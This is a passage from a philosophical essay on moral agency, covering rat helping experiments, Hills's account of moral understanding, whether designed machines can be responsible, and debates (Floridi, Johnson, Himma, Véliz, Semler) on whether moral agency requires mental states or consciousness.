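However, the quality of an intuition depends on its training. Huck's conscience is also quick and emotional, and he acquired it from people who accepted slavery. Holton quotes Twain's remark that a conscience can be "trained to approve any wild thing you want it to approve". If nobody around us notices or minds certain people's suffering, harm to those people won't correct our intuitions.

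### Animals moved by another's distress

The animals Rowlands calls moral subjects would act for moral reasons without having any principles, stated or implicit. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that when compassion moves an animal to help another creature, that creature's suffering is the animal's reason for helping. He doesn't hold the animal responsible, because it lacks the necessary control over what it does. His examples, which Nailer reviews, include an elephant that tried to lift a dying relative, a gorilla that carried an unconscious boy to an access gate, and a dog that defended a boy from a cougar.

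A Kantian will object that an animal that can't step back and examine its motives is simply controlled by them. Rowlands replies that examining a motive doesn't automatically give us control over it, because we may have no more control over the examination than over the motive. He calls the contrary assumption "the miracle of the meta". Nailer's basic account requires a desire about another's state of mind, so a bird that wants to feed its chicks but has no desire about their hunger doesn't qualify. He thinks the elephant and the gorilla may meet this requirement but the dog probably doesn't.

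Experiments can help answer this question, which stories about single animals can't settle. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) placed a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut in a clear plastic tube, for an hour a day over 12 days. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door from outside. Of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions, such as those with an empty tube or a toy rat. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, the rats opened both tubes about equally quickly and left an average of one or two chips for the other rat.

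The free rats may simply have wanted company. Bartal and colleagues found that rats kept opening the door even when this released the cagemate into a separate arena. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) suspected that those rats were still acting on what they had learned when release led to contact. Their own rats began with the separate arena and didn't learn to release the cagemate faster until release brought the two together.

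Later experiments better separated two possible reasons for freeing a trapped rat: its distress and the wish for its company. Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015) put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, and let its cagemate open a door to a dry area. The cagemates learned to open the door, but rarely did so when there was no water, although opening it would have given them the same company. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel (2020) found that rats would rescue a wet cagemate even if they couldn't join it afterwards. The wish for company therefore can't explain all the results, though it probably explains some of them.

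Even so, a rat that responds to another's distress may only want to end its own discomfort. Such a rat would leave if it could get out of earshot as easily as it could help, while a rat that cared about its cagemate would have a reason to stay.

Rats' helping is also selective. In a 2014 study, Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar one. Rats that had grown up with another strain from birth helped that strain and not their own. People also favour those they know, but they can ask whether they should, and there is no evidence that rats can. On the most generous reading, a rat that opens the door expects its action to free the other rat and is moved by the other's distress, which would make it a moral subject but not a moral agent.

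### How much can stay implicit?

The two-part account is too demanding if it requires people to work out consequences and apply a stated principle whenever they act, because it would then exclude Ted's kindness and the carer's quick reaction. Explicit reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of moral agency either. It is good evidence in an ordinary adult, because we already have reason to think she understands what she is saying. But Winfield's robots also calculated consequences and applied an explicit rule, and that didn't settle whether they were moral agents.

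Moral agency more plausibly requires implicit forecasts and principles than stated ones, but the requirement must be strict enough that a thermostat's metal strip doesn't count as "implicitly predicting" the room's temperature. The agent's expectations should change when they turn out to be wrong, and the standard it judges by should carry over to cases unlike those it learned from. A sophisticated enough regulator might meet both conditions, as might an animal, so they aren't enough for moral agency.

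A moral agent, in the sense adopted here, acts for moral reasons and can be held to moral standards by others. If acting for moral reasons were enough, Huck's reluctance would suffice and neither version would be necessary. But it makes little sense to hold someone to a standard she cannot consider, though she doesn't need to have it in mind when she acts or be able to state it as a general rule. Even a particularist who moved the hanging behind the prison walls could tell the disappointed crowd that their enjoyment was the problem. The carer could tell her patient that she grabbed his arm because he was about to fall, and listen if he answered that he would rather take the risk.

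## Understanding the principles and making them one's own

A controller with the 16 °C rule would spare the frail neighbour on the cold night. A critic can object that the controller only carries out the judgement of the programmer who wrote the rule, just as a thermostat carries out the judgement of whoever set it. Deborah Johnson and several other writers on machine ethics make a similar complaint about computers in general.

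According to the objection, a moral agent should understand why its principles are right, be able to examine and revise them, and have acquired them in the right way. Someone can meet one of these demands without meeting another. For example, a woman may understand why lying is wrong even though her parents were so strict that she could never seriously question it.

### Six abilities

In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) treats understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. She uses p for a moral judgement, q for the reason it is true, and p′ and q′ for a similar judgement and reason.

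Let p be "The owner was wrong to choose option A", and q be "It left a frail woman cold to make him slightly more comfortable". Let p′ be "He would be wrong to store his furniture in the lift", and q′ be "It would shut a frail woman in her flat to save him some trouble". A tenant who understands why p is true can do the following:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of p | She sees the point when a doctor tells her what a night at 12 °C can do to a frail person |
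| Explain p in her own words | She says, "He could have put on a jumper, and she couldn't do anything" |
| Conclude p from q | She hears who was cold and why, and concludes that he acted wrongly |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | She hears that the neighbour can't manage the stairs, and concludes that he shouldn't block the lift |
| Given p, supply q | She hears only that A was wrong, and picks out the neighbour's cold flat as the reason, not the price of gas |
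| Given p′, supply q′ | She hears only that blocking the lift would be wrong, and works out whom it would harm |

Hills requires all six abilities, but only to some extent. The controller has the third in a very narrow form, since it can infer from the temperatures and its rule that A is forbidden, but it can't conclude anything about the lift. An engineer could store a sentence about the dangers of cold next to the rule and have the controller display it on request, but that would imitate the second and fifth abilities only for this rule. Yet the controller can satisfy the two-part account without this understanding.

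However, a machine could in principle have all six abilities, and Semler argues that an entity without consciousness could have moral understanding.

Hills distinguishes understanding from knowledge, which people can get just by trusting someone reliable. It is sensible to believe a tax expert about how much money a higher sales tax would raise, but if she says that the tax would be morally wrong, most of us would ask why. Someone who takes her word for it may know that the tax is wrong, but he isn't responding to what makes it wrong, such as its effect on the poor. People can also understand without knowing. If a student reads in a generally unreliable textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths, she doesn't thereby know that he was evil, but she can understand why he was.

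The controller is like a person who takes every moral judgement on trust. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills, who says that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", while others merely have access to one.

But this is an ideal of virtue, and moral agency must require less. Hills accepts that children have to begin by trusting what others tell them, and that adults who lack some necessary experience may do better to trust good advice. A man who asks his priest about a hard moral question and does what the priest says is still a moral agent. It would be much harder to call him one if he needed to be told why he shouldn't kick people.

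Other philosophers think Hills has left something out. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters. A tenant who once spent a winter without heating may understand what is wrong with A better than one who can give the same explanation without having had that experience. That is plausible, but the second tenant surely understands enough for us to blame her if she chooses A. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) raises the more serious problem that someone can explain why an act is wrong without grasping how its wrongness bears on what to do. Some psychopathic offenders may be like this. If so, a moral agent also needs the ability to get from "this is wrong" to "so I shouldn't do it".

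### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to refrain from taking it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to refrain to win, and feels defeated when it doesn't. The other addict doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt called him a wanton, a category that also includes all nonhuman animals and very young children. A wanton may be extremely good at working out how to get what he wants. The predictive controller compares plans but has no preference about its own target, so it is at best a wanton.

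An engineer could add something that looks like a higher-order desire. Suppose the controller minimises the harm score from the cold night, with a weight w on the neighbour's discomfort, and the promise to the other tenant rules out option C. The engineer adds a second program that doubles w after any night when the neighbour's flat falls below 16 °C.

| Night | w | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
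|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 10.8 | B |

The second program, which revised the controller's standard after one bad night, is another regulator, with the weight w as its control and 16 °C as its set point. If the owner lowered that set point to 10 °C, the neighbour would stay at 12 °C every night and w would never change.

Gary Watson made a similar point about people in 1975. If a desire to smoke can be an alien force, so can a desire not to have that desire, and it isn't clear why being at a higher level should give it any authority. Adding a third level would only raise the same question. Watson suggested looking at what people value instead of how many levels of desire they have. The unwilling addict wants to quit because he thinks the drug is ruining his life, and having that reason makes the wish his own. The controller has no reason for preferring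 16 °C to 10 °C.

Kant's idea of autonomy also makes reasons central. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it acts on a law that it gives itself, and heteronomous when it follows a law because of something else, such as a desire or another person's command. The law comes from reason, so it is the same for everyone, and we can't choose whatever principles we like. A man who identifies wholeheartedly with his cruelty doesn't make cruelty a law. A tenant who learned from her mother that she shouldn't leave others in the cold can still act autonomously, provided that she now accepts the principle because she sees that it is justified. Kant's standard is very high. Many people whom we rightly blame have probably never reflected on their principles in this way, so it is more reasonable to require only that they be able to do so.

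In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of agency, which help show how much the critic is asking for. All three are more demanding than the broad sense in which even a thermostat is an agent.

- **Intentional agency** is the capacity to set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. A tenant who wants to be warm, believes that the dial controls the heating and decides to turn it up has this capacity.
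- **Reflective agency** adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. The tenant notices how little she minds about her neighbour and wishes she minded more.
- **Rational agency** adds the ability to assess whether those attitudes and actions are justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct. She asks whether her comfort is worth her neighbour's cold, decides that it isn't, and resolves to keep her heating down whenever the boiler is short of heat.

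Long and colleagues introduce these grades to ask which AI systems might be moral patients. They mention moral agency only in a footnote, where they say that many philosophers tie it to rationality because people must be able to reason about their actions to be accountable for them. They also think many animals have limited forms of all three grades, so the boundaries are not sharp.

Like the controller that adjusts w, software that sets its own goals may never evaluate whether they are justified. Long and colleagues describe Voyager, a 2023 program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It chooses its next task, writes code to carry it out and keeps a library of the skills it has learned. But its designers told it to discover as many different things as possible, and it chooses its tasks to serve that aim.

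Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe a much deeper change. A boy takes his values from his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he starts to feel uncomfortable about the killing, goes through an identity crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. We can easily believe this of a man, but Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we could even imagine it of a robot.

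We can imagine this only of a robot very unlike Winfield's. The mercenary's discomfort must have had a source, perhaps sympathy for his victims or something he heard outside his father's house. A robot would similarly need more than one source of value, so that it could use some of its values to criticise others.

### Control tables and brainwashed philosophers

Suppose engineers built such a robot, and it understood its principles as well as we understand ours. Some philosophers think it still wouldn't be responsible for what it did, because of where its principles came from.

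Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, consider agents whose behaviour depends on a table. A heating controller's table, for example, might list what to do at each combination of temperatures. They distinguish the view of a user, who sees only the outputs and may not be able to tell whether the table can change, from that of the designer, who can tell. They argue that if nothing can modify the table, the agent differs from a human being from the designer's view. It isn't a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They conclude that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify its whole table and can learn.

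The conclusion about the fixed table is convincing, but it holds because the agent can't change, not because somebody made it. The conclusion about the modifiable table is about the designer, and leaves open whether the agent is also responsible. If a father brings up his son to steal and the son commits burglaries at thirty, both are to blame.

Hakli and Mäkelä try to show something more difficult, that the robot itself isn't responsible. Critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to reflect on their values, and roboticists reply that they will build it into later robots. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that a robot has every such capacity. They suggest that it could still not be a moral agent, because engineers gave it those capacities.

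The argument relies on an example by Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but can't persuade her, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove the values that compete with philosophy and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and fully endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since the two no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way, the difference in autonomy must lie in how they came to have their values.

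This is a problem for any view on which endorsing one's values is enough to make them one's own. Beth can't discover by reflection that something has gone wrong, because she reflects using the values the brainwashers gave her.

Beth had values of her own until the dean had them removed, but a new robot has no earlier values to remove. For this situation, Hakli and Mäkelä use another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent with values it can't get rid of. Mele counts these values as compelled, even though the devil didn't override any earlier ones. Hakli and Mäkelä think the same is true of robots. Even a robot that learns needs something to make it learn, such as a reward function, a formula that determines which results count as good. The designers choose this function and the robot can't discard it, so its values are compelled even if it later behaves in ways that surprise its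 designers.

Hakli and Mäkelä are right that surprising behaviour isn't enough, since a loaded die can surprise the person who loaded it. Their claim about values that we can't discard is weaker. Most parents didn't choose to love their children and couldn't stop if they tried, but we still praise and blame them for what they do out of love. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution, unlike an engineer, isn't an agent, because they say explicitly that a compelled value needn't come from an agent.

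### Upbringing, training and programming

The standard reply to such arguments is that nobody chooses the values and capacities they start with. We get our first principles from our parents and our capacity for sympathy from evolution, so if having an outside source disqualified robots from moral agency, it would disqualify us too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object to the kind of outside influence, not to all outside influence. They then need to explain how programming differs from bringing up a child.

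Frankfurt thought no such account was necessary. In a passage Gudmunsen quotes, he wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On this view a designed robot could be responsible, but so could Beth, which many people find hard to accept.

Fischer thinks that brainwashing an adult can leave her with a way of making decisions that isn't her own, but that agents can own the way of making decisions they start with, even if somebody designed it. In Mele's example of a designed agent, a goddess called Diana assembles the fertilised egg that becomes Ernie, arranging its atoms so that thirty years later he will think carefully and then do what she wants. Fischer holds that Ernie can be responsible for doing it. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on an agent's history, but argues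 that Ernie's case does not defeat compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

Gudmunsen finds it more natural to say that neither Beth nor Ernie is responsible, so he has to explain how they differ from the rest of us. He borrows the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source of an action is the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. In a wide range of circumstances, the action would occur with that factor and not without it. When you travel home, the source is normally your decision to go. When Ernie acts, the source is Diana's choice of atoms. Gudmunsen holds that an agent isn't responsible for an action whose causal source is something another agent did.

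He limits the condition to other agents because of cases like that of a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. Even if the pothole is more strongly connected to the crash, we still blame the driver. He also doesn't require the other agent to intend the result, since people can manipulate someone as a side effect of pursuing another aim.

His condition separates the controller from the tenant quite well. If the programmer had typed 10 instead of 16, the controller would have chosen differently on almost every cold night. The tenant's mother had much less control over what her daughter did, since her daughter might have rebelled, or learned the same principle from a friend. Gudmunsen accepts that other people are the source of some of our habits and tastes, but he thinks they aren't the source of most of what an ordinary adult does. They may be for someone indoctrinated by a cult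 from birth, and he thinks such a person probably isn't responsible in general.

Training a machine falls between these cases. Engineers choose the examples and the reward, but they don't write each response. They are still the source of a choice if a small change in the reward would reliably have changed it, but they have a weaker claim if the machine would have made the same choice after many different kinds of training.

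Gudmunsen concludes that design usually rules out responsibility but doesn't have to. He thinks the most promising way to make a responsible machine is to let it evolve, so that its actions come from evolutionary forces rather than a designer's decisions. In a later paper, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

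His own examples raise a difficulty for the proposal about evolution. He says that people designed dogs, because they bred them for particular purposes over many generations. An engineer who runs an artificial evolution and decides which programs survive seems to design them in much the same way. She could avoid this by not selecting for any particular behaviour, but then she would have little reason to expect the result to care about morality.

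It is also unclear why evolution should be a better source of principles than a thoughtful designer. Suppose two machines have the same principles, understand them equally well and are equally able to revise them, but one evolved and an engineer designed the other. If the neighbour complained about the cold, both would understand her explanation and could change their minds. It is hard to see why she should hold only the evolved one to its promises.

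How someone acquired their values matters more clearly as evidence of whether they can question them. Brainwashers and cults try to remove whatever their victims could use to criticise what they are told, so we have reason to doubt that the victims can still question their values. Ordinary parents can't do this, because their children also learn from friends, books and experience. A programmer can do it completely, by writing every standard the machine has, including those it would use to assess the others. But she doesn't have to, and a machine that got its values from many conflicting sources would be more like a child with ordinary parents.

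This doesn't remove the difficulty about Beth, who can reflect as well as Ann can. One explanation for our reaction is that the dean has done her a terrible wrong, and it seems cruel to hold her to values he forced on her. Time may also make a difference. If Beth found out what he had done, and ten years later had looked hard at her old life and still preferred philosophy, it would be more natural to treat her choices as her own.

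Mele has more recently asked whether a responsible agent must have a certain kind of history or must only lack a bad one. The question matters for agents who have just come into existence with all of an adult's abilities. Suppose a laboratory makes a duplicate of the tenant overnight, without trying to influence what she will do, and the neighbour knocks on the duplicate's door and complains that she is freezing. The duplicate understands the complaint and can ask whether her own comfort justifies the cold downstairs. If she shrugs and shuts the door, someone who thinks responsibility requires past choices must say that she isn't to blame, at least not yet, while someone who requires only the absence of manipulation can blame her immediately. The second answer seems better.

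## Whether moral agency needs mental states or consciousness

The duplicate tenant has an adult's thoughts and feelings from her first moment. A laboratory might instead build a machine that answers the door and discusses the neighbour's complaint as sensibly as she would, but feels nothing. The machine would lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there would be nothing it is like to be that machine. The two-part account includes no condition about feeling, so it seems the machine could be a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about whether it could, and even about whether a moral agent needs beliefs and desires.

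### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the least demanding account of moral agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they defend "mind-less morality", the view that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

Floridi and Sanders base their argument on levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer considers when describing something. An estate agent may describe a flat by its price and floor area, while a heating engineer may describe it by its temperature and how fast it loses heat. Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. Floridi (2013), who reworks the argument in *The Ethics of Information*, compares this with Alan Turing's test for intelligence. Turing didn't try to define intelligence. He limited the judge to a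 typed conversation and asked whether a machine could pass for a person at that level.

If an agent is anything that affects its surroundings, an earthquake is an agent. Floridi and Sanders therefore describe systems in more detail and apply three criteria: interactivity with the environment, autonomy (changing state without an outside prompt) and adaptability (changing the rules that govern those changes in response to experience).

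Floridi applies them to what a video camera would show in about 30 seconds. These are some of his verdicts:

| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surprisingly, Floridi counts the thermostat as adaptable, though he soon afterwards says that a hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature is not. Perhaps he thinks of turning the dial as an interaction that changes the thermostat's rule. Either way, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by these criteria, because it changes state only when something outside it prompts the change.

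A learning program does better. Floridi's example is MENACE, a system for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in 1961. MENACE has a box for each of the 304 positions in which it may have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. Suppose a box holds three red, three blue and three green beads, and the operator draws a red one. If MENACE wins the game, the operator puts back four red beads, which raises the chance of drawing red from that box from 33% to 50%. After a tied game the operator puts back two, making the chance 40%, and after a loss none, making it 25%. After enough games played this way, MENACE never loses.

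Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what we observe:

- **A single game.** MENACE responds to its opponent, and the position doesn't settle which move it will make, so it is interactive and autonomous. But nobody can see it learn, so it isn't adaptable.
- **A series of games.** Its play improves, so it is adaptable too, and therefore an agent.
- **The boxes and the instructions.** The operator follows the same instructions throughout, and only the number of beads changes. MENACE is no longer adaptable, and no longer an agent.

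Whether the thermostat that learned its owner's schedule is an agent also depends on the level at which it is observed. The owner sees that it responds to the dial, that it turns up the heat at six without anyone touching it, and that it didn't do so a month ago, so at his level it is an agent. It isn't one at the level of an engineer who can read its memory, because she sees one fixed rule for counting turns of the dial.

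Floridi calls an agent a moral agent if it can perform an action that can cause moral good or evil. Heating the flat at six can leave the frail neighbour cold, so the learning thermostat is a moral agent at the owner's level of abstraction. This is hard to accept because the thermostat has no information about the neighbour.

Floridi supports his definition with an example of two agents, H and W, that monitor hospital patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods based on results. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a program, but we can't tell which is which at the chosen level of description. Floridi concludes that if the human is a moral agent, so is the program. But the two are indistinguishable only because his description omits everything that might distinguish them. If we considered only weight, we couldn't distinguish a nurse from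 an equally heavy sack of flour, but that wouldn't make the flour a moral agent.

Floridi accepts that we choose a level of abstraction for a purpose and have to justify that purpose. His level is good for finding out what is causing harm and stopping it, but poor for deciding whom to hold to moral standards, because for that we want to know why H killed the patient.

Grodzinsky and colleagues prefer the designer's level, at which we can see the table that controls the agent. Floridi has a good answer to the objection that a visible mechanism rules out moral agency. Neuroscience might one day describe us at a level where our learning looks like the unchanging operation of a mechanism, but we wouldn't conclude that there had never been any moral agents. This answer doesn't show, however, that the three criteria are enough for moral agency.

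### Morality as a threshold

To distinguish good moral agents from evil ones without looking at their motives, Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the quantities observable at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. They think this works particularly well for software, where the quantities are numbers.

Suppose the neighbour's flat must not fall below 16 °C. On the cold night, option A violates this threshold because her flat falls to 12 °C, while options B and C meet it. The test is so strict that a controller would count as evil if it let her flat fall to 15.9 °C once in ten winters. The test also doesn't cover anything outside the chosen quantities, such as the promise that option C breaks.

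The controller doesn't have to know that there is a threshold, because a visitor with a thermometer could do all the judging. Under the two-part account the agent predicts and evaluates, whereas here an observer evaluates what the agent has done, and nobody has to predict anything. If Floridi and Sanders are right, a moral agent doesn't have to predict the consequences of its actions or evaluate them. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a critique of their work, objects that they in effect treat moral agents as systems seen at a particular level.

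One objection is that these moral agents aren't responsible for anything. Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. He and Sanders deliberately distinguish holding something accountable, which means identifying it as the source of a good or bad outcome, from judging it responsible, which requires it to have the right mental states. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, explains the distinction with their example of parents who identify a child as the source of some mischief without considering the child fully responsible. When a program causes harm, Floridi says, we can re-engineer it, just as we can build higher banks to prevent a flood without punishing the river.

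Floridi and Sanders intended their moral agents to be exempt from blame, so pointing this out doesn't refute them. The river is a bigger problem for them, because we can identify it as the source of the flood without having any reason to call it a moral agent. Floridi can answer that the river doesn't adapt as a program does, and this difference matters to engineers, who have to watch a learning system more closely than a fixed one. But MENACE also adapts, and it gets better at noughts and crosses without getting any closer to answering for what it does. Floridi and Sanders have described something useful, but it is closer to what Moor calls an ethical impact agent than to a moral agent in the sense adopted here.

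### Johnson's requirement of a reason to act

Deborah Johnson asks for more. In a paper of 2006 she argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Tollon reports her five conditions for an action that we can judge morally, and the owner who chooses option A meets them all:

1. The agent has inner states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, that together make up a reason to act. The owner wants to be warm and believes that turning the dial will warm him.
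2. There is an outward, bodily event. He turns the dial.
3. The inner state directly causes that event. He turns the dial because of what he wants and believes.
4. The event has an outward effect. The flat below gets colder.
5. The effect is on a moral patient. A frail woman lives there.

Johnson concedes that a computer may meet the last four conditions but denies that it can meet the first, because its designers supply whatever purposes it has. She thinks greater independence won't change this, since future computers will still be the products of human decisions. However, she regards computers as moral entities rather than morally neutral ones, because people build their own purposes into them and the results can help or harm others.

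Her conditions specify the inner states that the two-part account assumes, but they don't require the agent to evaluate anything by a moral principle. The owner who turns the dial without thinking of his neighbour has still done something that we can judge morally. This improves on the two-part account, because a definition of moral agency should cover people who could have considered the morality of an action and didn't.

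Tollon says that Johnson's argument is circular. Computers can't be moral agents unless they can perform moral actions, and her only reason for denying that they can is that they lack the mental states of human moral agents. He also appeals to the problem of other minds. We can't observe another person's beliefs and desires or prove that they exist, so we infer them from what the person says and does. If moral agency required inner states that we could verify, we couldn't count even human beings as moral agents.

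The charge of circularity is too harsh, because Johnson's first condition has an independent justification. Without that condition, we couldn't distinguish a man who hits someone on purpose from one who does so during a seizure.

The argument from other minds rests on a confusion between what moral agency is and how we find out about it. Murder requires an intention, which juries can't observe and have to infer from evidence, but nobody suggests that we should therefore define murder by observable behavior alone. Tollon is right that we should judge machines by evidence too, and that it would be unfair to demand a certainty about them that we never have about people. But the same behavior may be weaker evidence in a machine, because a program that prints a complaint about the cold may only be repeating a stored sentence, while I know that a person who makes the same complaint has a body and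 a history much like mine.

Tollon adopts a version of Floridi and Sanders's criteria instead of Johnson's conditions. He replaces "autonomy" with independence from human control, because philosophers use "autonomy" to mean much more than that. An email filter that learns which messages its user wants would count as an agent under these criteria. But Tollon thinks Floridi and Sanders are wrong to reserve responsibility for beings with the right psychological states. Both the thesis and *Do others mind?* (2021) conclude that a machine might one day be responsible for something when no human is, whether or not anyone could punish it.

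Functionalism about the mind holds that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the part it plays in producing behaviour and other mental states. A functionalist can therefore keep Johnson's first condition without defining agency by 30 seconds of video. A machine would meet the condition if it had states that played the right part. Anyone who still wants to exclude the machine has to say what else it lacks, and the usual answer is consciousness.

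### Two arguments for consciousness

Himma's argument in 2009 that moral agency presupposes consciousness goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent can deliberate about what it ought to do, can understand moral rules, and is accountable for following them.
2. Deliberating and understanding are conscious activities. Something with no inner experience may process a rule, but it doesn't weigh it or grasp it.
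3. Holding someone accountable involves praise and blame, reward and punishment, and these depend on the person's finding some things pleasant and others unpleasant.
4. Only a conscious being can find anything pleasant or unpleasant.
5. Therefore only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

Himma concludes that machines could be moral agents only if they could be conscious. If he is right, the two-part account must either add consciousness as a condition or define "evaluate" as something only a conscious being can do.

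The second step is open to doubt because people sometimes work things out without being aware of it, as when the answer to a question occurs to someone hours after she stopped thinking about it. The third step seems to treat being blameworthy and being punishable as the same thing. We blame tyrants who died centuries ago, though nothing we say can hurt them now. Himma could reply that the tyrants were conscious when they committed their crimes. They were, but we blame them for what they did and why, not because they would have disliked being blamed.

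Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a different reason. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that is physically just like one of us but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise exactly as people do, and feel neither sympathy nor guilt. Véliz thinks that today's algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither could be a moral agent. By "sentience" she means the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Her main argument has these steps:

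1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and not merely do what those reasons recommend.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something, so that the reason matters to it.
3. A being that feels nothing can't value anything. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weights.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies feel nothing.
5. Therefore neither can be moral agents.

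Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and aren't a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like.

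On Véliz's view, both foreseeing consequences and judging them depend on feeling. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". When we consider an action, we imagine what it would do to people and flinch or feel pleased. A controller can predict that the neighbour's flat will be 12 °C, but according to Véliz it can't appreciate what that would mean for the neighbour, so it can evaluate only the number.

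Véliz supports the third step with David Hume's claim that beliefs can't move us to act without passions. But Hume also thought that some passions are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. If a passion can motivate us while we hardly feel it, Hume's theory gives only weak support to the idea that the feeling is what motivates us.

She also argues that rules make poor substitutes for moral judgement. A program with a rule against making people cry would not vaccinate a child, and a programmer who added an exception for vaccines would soon need another. This is a good objection to simple rules. But the program fails because it can't determine when crying matters, and a program with feelings would make the same mistake if it followed the same rule.

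Finally, Véliz warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who make and use them will escape blame. This danger is real and gives us reason to be careful about what we say, but it isn't evidence that a machine can't be a moral agent.

### A moral agent that feels nothing

Semler imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it anything except phenomenal consciousness. The robot may have access consciousness, meaning that information in its states is available for reasoning, memory and action, and Semler thinks a moral agent needs this. She argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires.

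The first is the capacity to act intentionally, which Semler connects with beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and bring her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often has a distinctive feel, but a teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard and feel nothing in particular about it. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler objects that any pleasure we feel when we get what we want is an effect of satisfying the desire, not the desire itself.

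Moral agents also need moral concepts. Semler sets a fairly high standard for having them, which probably includes being able to combine concepts in new ways and to distinguish moral rules from conventions. But she denies that it includes first-hand experience. We can have the concept of sandpaper without touching any, as long as we know that it is rough. Similarly, the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

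The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares moral wrongness with colour. A blind woman with a device that detects the frequency of light could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about red, but in his view she would miss the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would miss part of the meaning of "wrong" in the same way. Semler replies that the blind woman could learn that blue calms people and even find out why, and that it is implausible that she has no concept of red.

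The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. People often notice suffering because it upsets them, but they can also learn of it from a description, and Semler thinks it doesn't matter which way they learn of it. Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel moved by a reason. Semler answers that we sometimes decide correctly when we don't feel moved, or when our feelings favor the wrong choice. If someone made a series of sensible moral decisions and we discovered that no feelings had influenced them, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons.

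Moral understanding is the hardest of the four. None of Hills's six abilities seems to require experience, since they all concern following, giving and applying explanations. But many people would say that a being that has never felt anything can't really understand why it is wrong to hurt someone. Semler points out that we constantly have to understand things we haven't experienced. A man who has never been a refugee can understand why a refugee's situation matters, and if he couldn't, he would have too easy an excuse for ignoring it. We can also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what its suffering feels like.

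These examples all involve people who have felt something. Véliz claims that a small amount of experience is enough to build on, not that none is necessary. Semler admits that no existing being understands morality without consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain would help someone understand morality in general.

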